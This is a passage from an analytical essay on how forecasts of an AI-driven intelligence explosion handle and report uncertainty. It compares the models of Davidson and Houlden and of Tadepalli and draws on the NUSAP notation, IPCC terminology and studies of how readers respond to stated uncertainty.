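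For efficiency growth he combines four estimates. He gives half the weight to 1.17 a year, which is based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. He splits the other half equally among estimates of 0.99 for training language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and 0.09 for the part of past language-model gains that didn't depend on growing scale. The weighted average is 0.92.

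Tadepalli sets the spread of g_ν to the average of the uncertainties within the four estimates and ignores how far apart they are. The lowest estimate, 0.09, is therefore nearly six standard deviations below the median, and the simulation will practically never draw it, although its source carries a sixth of the weight. Drawing from each source in proportion to its weight would represent the disagreement better. The efficiency condition would then be almost impossible in a sixth of draws and more likely on average in the rest, and about 57% of all draws would meet it, against 56% in the published simulation. The pooling therefore hides a serious disagreement but barely changes the overall share. The disagreement would matter a great deal if the lowest estimate were the right one for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, because the efficiency returns would then be about 0.1.

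Across 200,000 draws, the efficiency condition holds in 56% and the capability condition in 85%. Both hold in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. Tadepalli considers this finding more robust than the 49% figure because it doesn't depend on whether either return is above 1.

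The chosen ranges affect these results too. The median of the capability returns across the draws is 2.01, below the baseline of 3.45, because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their baselines than above them. The range for σ also stops at 0.83, which excludes values of 1 or more, where tasks could substitute for one another and the capability condition would always hold. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how readily labour and computation substitute for each other in research is 2.58, although they measured a different kind of computation. Even if the capability condition held in every draw, an explosion would occur in 56% of them, so the limit on σ can't change the result by more than seven percentage points.

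### Why the 49% is not a probability

The 49% is the share of draws in which both conditions hold. Tadepalli says it isn't the probability of an explosion. He chose the distributions to span the published evidence, not to describe how strongly he believes each value. A range that covers every published estimate gives some weight to estimates he may think are poor, and none to values nobody has published. He adds that even someone who fully accepted the model couldn't get a precise probability from such noisy historical data.

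His growth rates also come from different periods. The figure for research labour mostly covers the period since late 2022, while the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025. The efficiency returns are so close to 1 that a small mismatch could move them to the other side of 1.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, by contrast, the ranges are meant to express their own beliefs, including adjustments that no published estimate contains, so the share of runs with a given outcome can serve as their personal probability of it. That probability is only as good as their judgement about the ranges. Davidson now considers the range for the limit too narrow, so the 18% doesn't fully express what he believes.

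### Which input matters most

Knowing that the inputs are uncertain doesn't tell a researcher which of them to measure. Tadepalli answers this with a variance-based sensitivity index, also called a first-order Sobol index. He gives each draw a score of 1 if it produces an explosion and 0 if it doesn't. When the share of explosions is 0.49, the variance of the scores is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. For each input he then works out how much variance would remain, on average, if someone learned that input's exact value and stayed uncertain about the rest:

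index = 1 − (average variance remaining ÷ total variance)

An index of 0 means knowing the input alone wouldn't help predict the outcome, and an index of 1 means knowing it would be enough to predict the outcome exactly.

Efficiency growth has an index of 0.45, followed by research labour growth at 0.11, and none of the other four inputs is above 0.02. Efficiency growth is so far ahead because its value alone settles the efficiency condition in nearly half of draws. Research labour always grows by at least 0.64 a year in the simulation, so an explosion is impossible in the roughly 18% of draws where efficiency grows more slowly than that. In another 29% or so, efficiency grows faster than 1.15, the highest rate for research labour, so the condition is certain to hold. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

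Learning all five other inputs together would remove 24% of the variance. This share and the share for efficiency growth alone add up to 69%. Removing the remaining 31% would require knowing efficiency growth and the other inputs at the same time, because the condition is a comparison. For example, if we know that efficiency grows by 0.9 a year, we can conclude little about whether the condition holds until we also know whether research labour grows by 0.7 or by 1.1.

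The index measures the effect of the uncertainty the modeller assigned to each input. Time-horizon growth scores zero because METR's data give it a narrow range and because the capability condition usually holds anyway. If the range for efficiency growth were narrower, its index would fall, even though efficiency would matter just as much to an explosion. The model leaves out the limit on software and the computation for experiments, so the ranking can't show whether measuring either would be more useful than measuring efficiency growth. In 40% of draws from Davidson and Houlden's model, the limit on software alone rules out ten years of progress in one year. Tadepalli's advice to measure efficiency growth first is good for estimating whether an explosion would start, but less helpful for estimating how far it would go.

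### Inputs that ought to move together

Both simulations draw each input independently, although some of the inputs are clearly linked. In Davidson and Houlden's model, both p and r depend on λα. They acknowledge in an appendix that it might seem better to draw λα and β, the more basic quantities, and calculate r from them. Drawing p and r separately implies values of β anywhere from 0.04 to 1.5.

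They reply that their evidence is about r itself, because historical data show how fast software grew relative to research effort. If the data give an r of 2 and someone then learns that λα is higher than expected, they should raise their estimate of β and leave r at 2. This is a good defence because growth data reveal little about β beyond its ratio to λ. Drawing β independently would discard that information.

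The defence doesn't apply to the initial speed-up. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, the speed-up depends on α, the weight of labour in research. With λ at 0.6, it is about 4 if α is 0.25, 15 if α is 0.5, and 59 if α is 0.75. If a shortage of computation makes extra labour nearly useless, the speed-up, r and p should all be low. But the simulation is as likely to combine a low p with a 30-fold speed-up as with a twofold one.

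This matters less than one might expect. If the speed-up and r always rose and fell together, and p and the limit stayed at their medians, the chance of three years of progress in one would be about 56%. The chance of ten years in one would rise by only one or two percentage points.

The distance to the limit and r are also linked, because the last adjustment to r assumes that software is about 10 orders of magnitude from its limit. That adjustment leaves r at 1.2. It would leave r at about 1.4 if the limit were 16 orders of magnitude away, and at 0.85 if it were 6. Accounting for this link would raise the chance of ten years of progress in one year by about two percentage points.

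The limit's range of 6 to 16 OOMs is the sum of two ranges, 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and the brain and 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain. Spreading probability evenly across the total also assumes that both parts are always high together or low together. If they were independent, totals near the middle would be more likely, and the chance of a limit beyond 15 OOMs would fall from 10% to 2%. The chance of ten years of progress in one year would still be about 18%, because limits below 10 OOMs would also become less likely, offsetting the drop in very distant limits.

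Tadepalli's two conditions share a denominator, so a draw with slow growth in research labour makes both easier to meet. If the conditions were unrelated, both would hold in 0.56 × 0.85, or 48%, of draws, compared with 49% in the simulation. He draws the six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources, but quantities measured separately can still be correlated. For example, faster progress in algorithms should raise both efficiency growth and software's share of horizon growth. Including this correlation would probably change the result little, because the capability condition is rarely the one that fails.

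Davidson and Houlden expected that more sophisticated sampling wouldn't significantly affect their results, and these checks support that expectation. Each link between inputs changes the ten-year figure by a point or two, while raising the top of the range for the limit from 12 OOMs to 22 changes it by twenty points.

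## How the uncertainty should be reported

Adam Scholl, who had asked why the ranges for gains over the brain stopped where they did, also objected that Davidson and Houlden's long paper, with its growth equations and Monte Carlo simulation, made their forecast look far more rigorous than the evidence justified, though he didn't think the model had too many parameters. Many people want to know how fast AI might take off, and some might make different decisions if they knew. Few would spend hours on the paper, as he had, and he expected the rest to overestimate how much evidence supported the main forecast. He particularly disliked the promise to estimate "exactly" how dramatic an explosion would be.

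Davidson answered that the model is four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input from several angles. He thought dropping the simulation would have made the forecast worse, because he would have understood less well what his own guesses implied. Readers would also have been unable to replace his guesses with theirs. He agreed that people easily overestimate the evidence behind work like this, partly because it is presented as a paper and most papers are much less speculative. An earlier draft repeated its caveats more often, but he cut some after reviewers called them excessive. He took Scholl's comments as a sign that he should have ignored those reviewers.

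He removed the word "exactly", which he had meant as a contrast with an earlier paper that argued progress could accelerate but didn't estimate how far. He also added near the top that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results, and in the table of inputs he described the limit as a massive remaining uncertainty.

Scholl and Davidson had different readers in mind. Lukas Finnveden tried the online version, found an error in a sum and worked out a simple explanation for each headline figure, which he could do only because the model was explicit. Someone who sees only "~60%" doesn't get that benefit. Davidson asked whether Scholl thought less detail would improve the predictions, but Scholl's objection doesn't depend on the answer. Forecasters can keep their equations and still make clear to a hurried reader how much of the forecast is guesswork.

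### Whether the worst input sets the accuracy

Another reader argued that a result is only as accurate as its least accurate input, so a sophisticated calculation with one very poor input may be worse than an informal guess. For example, the reader said, it would be pointless to calculate the area of a square to ten digits if we know its side only to within 10%.

That is right about the digits, but the general rule is wrong. A 10% error in the side produces an error of about 20% in the area, so the result is less accurate than its only input. Other results are more accurate than their worst input. If a result y is the product of two inputs raised to the powers a and b, and their errors are independent, then

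(error in log y)² = a² · (error in log x₁)² + b² · (error in log x₂)²

An uncertain input adds little error to a product if it is raised to a power close to zero. The takeoff model isn't a simple product, but its results also depend on some inputs much more than others. Davidson's rerun with a wider range for the limit showed that the limit hardly affects the chance of three years of progress in one year but strongly affects the chance of ten. The reader's rule is therefore wrong for the first result but a fair warning about the second, and a single caveat for the whole paper can't convey this difference.

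The usual way to test which inputs matter, changing one while holding the others at their default values, can also mislead. A reviewer of Davidson's 2023 report objected to this method in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, and wanted to know each input's effect averaged over the possible values of the rest. In the 2025 model, ten years of progress in one year requires r to start at about 1.5 or more, even if the limit is 16 OOMs away. With r fixed at its median of 1.2, no limit within its range would produce that outcome, so the limit would seem irrelevant. When r varies too, the range chosen for the limit changes the probability of that outcome almost fourfold.

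### Rounding, and grading the evidence

Davidson and Houlden round their results to one significant figure, so 57% becomes 60% and 18% becomes 20%. This keeps readers from mistaking sampling error for information. But a reader might reasonably take "about 20%" to mean between 15% and 25%, and plausible changes to the limit alone give figures from 7% to 27%. Rounding also distorts comparisons. The chance of ten years of progress in one year is one and a half times the chance of getting them in four months (18% against 12%), but after rounding it looks twice as large (20% against 10%).

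Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a fuller notation, NUSAP, in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). It attaches five things to a quantity: a numeral, a unit, a spread, an assessment of its reliability, and a pedigree, which grades how people arrived at the number. Later versions score the pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria. For the empirical basis, the scores are 4 for a large sample of direct measurements, 3 for a small sample, 2 for figures derived from a model or indirect data, 1 for an educated guess, and 0 for crude speculation. For validation, a check against independent measurements of the same quantity scores 4, and no check scores 0.

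On these two criteria, the inputs to Davidson and Houlden's model might score as follows.

| Input | Range | Empirical basis | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 2 for the original figure, 1 for most adjustments | 1 |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap between ASARA and the brain | 2 to 6 OOMs | 1 | 0 |
| Gains beyond the brain | 4 to 10 OOMs | 0 to 1 | 0 |
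| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0 |

Without the pedigree, a reader would conclude from the ranges that p is better known than r. The range for p spans only a factor of four, the narrowest of the three log-uniform ranges, but it has hardly any evidence behind it. The range for r spans a factor of nine and has the best evidence.

The scores are judgements, and another assessor might change several of them by a point. Averaging them into one grade for the forecast would be a mistake, because poor evidence for an input matters only as much as the result depends on that input. Poor evidence on p matters little, since p has a small effect. If the evidence on the gains beyond the brain is poor, the ten-year figure becomes much less reliable, while the three-year figure is almost unaffected.

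NUSAP users also have to decide whether a number is an estimate or a bound. Davidson and Houlden write that using only relevant data would help by "at least" 3 to 10 times, then use 10 as the upper end when they add up the gains. Similarly, the reviewer of the 2023 report noted that some of its evidence gave only a minimum for the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks to automate, and that the report seemed to average these minimums as if they were estimates. When several arguments each give a minimum for the same number, the highest minimum is the one to use.

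### Likelihood, confidence and ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which a single percentage combines. Its 2010 guidance for authors defines likelihood as the probability of an outcome and assigns terms to probability ranges. "Likely" means at least 66%, "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, and "unlikely" means at most 33%. Confidence, which runs from very low to very high, depends on how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well it agrees.

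Likelihood and confidence are both worth reporting because two people can give the same probability on very different evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both give heads a 50% chance, but only the second should change their estimate much after ten more tosses. Davidson and Houlden's 57% is closer to the second case. In the IPCC's terms, three years of progress in one would be about as likely as not and ten years would be unlikely, both with low confidence. Under the IPCC guidance, authors may omit the confidence level when it is high or very high. They should present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and explain why they are presenting them. An intelligence explosion would qualify as a major concern, but the paper would have to state the low confidence alongside the percentages.

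Readers often misinterpret the IPCC's probability terms when they appear without numbers. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers what probabilities sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. The volunteers' estimates were too close to 50%. They read "very likely" as well below the official minimum of 90%, even when they had the definitions in front of them. Printing the numbers beside the words brought their estimates closer to the official meanings.

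Another way to express low confidence is to give a range of probabilities that shows how much the result changes under different defensible modelling choices. The figures below marked "about" are rough calculations using the published recursion, with minor inputs held at their medians.

| Change to the model | Three years in one | Ten years in one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 18% |
| Start the estimate of r from chess (median 0.7) | About 30% | About 5% |
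| Leave out the correction for fixed hardware scales (median r of 2.1) | About 80% | About 35% |
| Limit of 6 to 12 OOMs | Barely changes | 7% |
| Limit of 6 to 22 OOMs | Barely changes | 27% |
| Hold r constant until the limit | About 65% | 33% |
| Research can't speed up without more chips | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |

The first five changes put the chance of three years of progress between 30% and 80%, and the chance of ten years between 5% and 35%. These ranges aren't confidence intervals, because the probability that they contain the right figure is unknown. Changing several choices at once would produce more extreme results.

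Unlike the other rows, the last row changes the equations. Davidson and Houlden's two variants, which add retraining and a gradual approach to ASARA, keep the same law of motion, so they can't reveal an error in it. Climate researchers often compare models built by different groups, although those models also share many assumptions. Takeoff modellers have fewer models to compare, and those models estimate different things. Tadepalli's 49%, which he doesn't regard as a probability, concerns whether progress would keep accelerating, so it can't simply be treated as a second estimate alongside the 57%.

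### Allowing for a wrong model

A range from 0% to 80% is accurate but not very useful unless someone also judges how likely each model is to be right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may be wrong. Allowing for this gives

chance of outcome = P(sound) · P(outcome if sound) + P(flawed) · P(outcome if flawed)

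"Probing the Improbable" explains why estimates of very unlikely catastrophes should include the chance that the calculation is flawed, using the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as a test case. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation is flawed, and one in a thousand that disaster follows if it is, then the flawed case alone contributes one in a million, and the original estimate hardly affects the total.

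Takeoff probabilities are much larger, so the flawed case can't swamp them in this way, but it can still move them a long way. Suppose someone accepts the 20% chance of ten years of progress in one if the model is sound, but thinks the model has only a 50% chance of being sound. If it is flawed, they think the chance is somewhere between 5% and 50%. The overall chance is then

lowest: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125

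highest: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.35

The next table shows how the answer depends on trust in the model.

| Chance that the model is sound | Overall, if the chance otherwise is 5% to 50% | Overall, if the chance otherwise could be anything |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% to 26% | 16% to 36% |
| 50% | 12.5% to 35% | 10% to 60% |
| 20% | 8% to 44% | 4% to 84% |

In the last column, the width of the range always equals the chance that the model is flawed. For a person with no opinion about what happens if the model fails, more careful estimates of its inputs therefore can't make the range narrower than that chance.

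The outside figures of 5% and 50% reflect specific ways the estimate could be wrong. The true chance could be 5% or less if a fixed stock of chips holds back research, or 50% or more if AI systems make discoveries that no number of human researchers could. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their model leaves out both a radically new form of progress and the possibility that present methods stop yielding progress soon after ASARA arrives. They conclude that it underestimates the chances of both very large and very small explosions.

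The correction has weaknesses. No one has a record of how often takeoff models turn out to be right, so the 50% is another guess. The correction also treats a model as either sound or flawed, though one with slightly wrong equations may still give a nearly correct answer. And someone who has already widened the input ranges because they distrust the equations would be counting the same doubt twice. The correction is still useful because it makes forecasters state how much they trust the model, which a Monte Carlo simulation implicitly sets at 100%.

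Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith describe the same mistake in *Escape from Model-Land* (2019). They use "model-land" to mean a hypothetical world where all of a model's assumptions are true. Applying a probability calculated there to the real world requires a further argument. They suggest either testing the model repeatedly against outcomes that weren't used to build it, or having experts judge how it might be inadequate and adjust its results.

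The IPCC took the second way in its 2013 report. It reported ranges that covered the middle 90% of its models' projections of warming by the end of the century, but called them only "likely", meaning at least a 66% chance. It therefore allowed up to one chance in three, instead of one in ten, that actual warming would fall outside them.

Davidson and Houlden sometimes apply their model's results to the real world without arguing that they hold there. They write that the exact numbers aren't to be trusted, but that a more meaningful conclusion is that progress won't be 30 times faster. That claim is no more trustworthy than the limit they assumed. It would help to use the wording that the reviewer of the 2023 report asked for, which describes the results as conclusions of the model given certain estimates, instead of as conclusions of an "analysis".

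The same reviewer suggested that the earlier model's builder start it in 2012 and see how well it predicted the next ten years of AI progress, or identify its earliest surprising predictions so that people could check them. The first test is imperfect because the builder probably chose the inputs knowing what had happened. Neither test is possible yet for a model that begins on the day of full automation.

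### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Forecasters may worry that admitting so much uncertainty will make readers dismiss them. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested a similar worry in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a short text containing a figure, such as one on unemployment or immigration. They saw the figure alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it might be somewhat higher or lower.

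People who read about the uncertainty saw the figures as less certain, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Readers seem to take a range as a sign that someone has measured the uncertainty, whereas a vague warning leaves them to imagine how large it is. This is a reason to put "5% to 35%" in a headline rather than a general statement that the results are speculative.

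A later study addresses Scholl's concern more directly. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (2021), Claudia Schneider and colleagues ran two experiments in which they showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection reduces transmission of the virus. Some versions described the quality of the evidence as high, some as low, and others didn't mention it. People who saw the low rating trusted the information less than those who saw no rating, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and also thought eye protection was less effective. A high rating made no significant difference compared with no rating.

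So people who saw no rating responded as if the evidence were good. If readers of takeoff forecasts do the same, they will think a percentage without a grade is better supported than it is, as Scholl expected. A low rating slightly reduces trust, but that is no reason to leave it out, because readers should trust a number less when the evidence for it is poor.

These experiments are only a partial guide to reporting a takeoff forecast. They concerned present facts and the effects of a health measure, while takeoff would be unprecedented. Most participants were members of the public with no decision to make, and an official who has to act on a forecast may read it differently. The experiments also measured trust more than understanding. Someone can trust "5% to 35%" and still wrongly assume that 20% is the most likely value, or that anything outside the range is impossible.

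### How a paper for policymakers words it

In a September 2026 paper for policymakers, Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, give no overall probability of an intelligence explosion. They write in the abstract that preliminary evidence suggests one could happen, and in the main text they call it a coherent possibility consistent with the evidence.

They then grade the evidence on each obstacle separately. On diminishing returns, the evidence suggests an explosion remains possible, though the data are limited and the models simplified. They call the evidence on computation mixed and the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks indirect, and say they lack direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs. These grades work much like a pedigree in words, letting a policymaker see the weakest parts of the argument, which a single figure of 60% would not reveal.

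The reporting of r is weaker. The main text gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research and says that uncertainty is substantial, but the 90% intervals appear only in an endnote. Rounded to one decimal place, they are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three extend below the threshold of 1, but a reader who skips the endnote sees only estimates above it. The endnote also doesn't say which interval belongs to which field, and it gives the ends to three decimal places, which suggests far more precision than such wide intervals allow.

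The main text states its conditions clearly when it projects a tenfold acceleration within a year and a half, but that time is a single figure based on the average of the three fields. Their supplement shows how to calculate it:

time to a tenfold pace ≈ 4.5 months × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 2^(−(λ−β)))

With the average λ of 1.40 and the average β of 1.01, the estimate is about 17 months. The estimate varies widely if λ stays at 1.40 and β changes to match other values of r.

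| Value of r | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (highest central estimate) | 11 months |
| 1.39 (from the averages of λ and β) | 17 months |
| 1.2 (lowest central estimate) | 27 months |
| 1.07 (bottom of the highest interval) | About five and a half years |
| 1 or less | Never |

Even within the central estimates, the longest time is more than double the shortest. Near the threshold, a small error in r is enough to change the forecast from a rapid explosion to none.

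A larger omission is that the main text by Chan and colleagues presents the three estimates as evidence about an explosion driven by software alone, without correcting them for growth in computation. The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, whose own correction for fixed computation puts all three below 1. Chan and colleagues explain in their supplement that growing computation biases the estimates upwards, and list reasons why r could be higher, such as gains made after training. Ho and Whitfill say more bluntly in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that empirical work so far has used flawed data and models.

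Chan and colleagues could have reported the uncertainty adequately by adding one sentence to the main text, saying that the 90% intervals together run from 0.4 to 3.2 and that correcting for fixed computation could bring all three central estimates below 1. All the necessary information is in their paper or its sources. If the experiments on trust apply to policymakers, including those numbers would have reduced the paper's credibility only slightly.

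### The headline rewritten

Davidson and Houlden's headline calls three years of progress in one probable (~60%) and ten years somewhat unlikely (~20%). A version that follows the practices above might read:

Suppose AI takes over all the research at an AI company, nobody pauses the work, and the company gets no more chips. A simple model then gives about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce ten years of progress in that time. Other reasonable inputs give 30% to 80% for three years and 5% to 35% for ten. Confidence in these figures is low. If research can't speed up without more chips, both chances are close to zero.

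The accompanying table would then mark where each input came from.

| Input | Value in the model | Source | Result it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace of software progress | Doubles every 3 months | Measured for training efficiency, then adjusted by judgement | Both |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 times | Surveyed, with calculations from the model's equations, then lowered by judgement | Three years |
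| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | Measured for image recognition, then adjusted five times, mostly by guesswork | Both |
| Gap between ASARA and the brain | 2 to 6 OOMs | Guessed, using rough estimates of the brain's computation | Ten years |
| Gains beyond the brain | 4 to 10 OOMs | Guessed, partly from interviews | Ten years |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | Guessed | Neither strongly |
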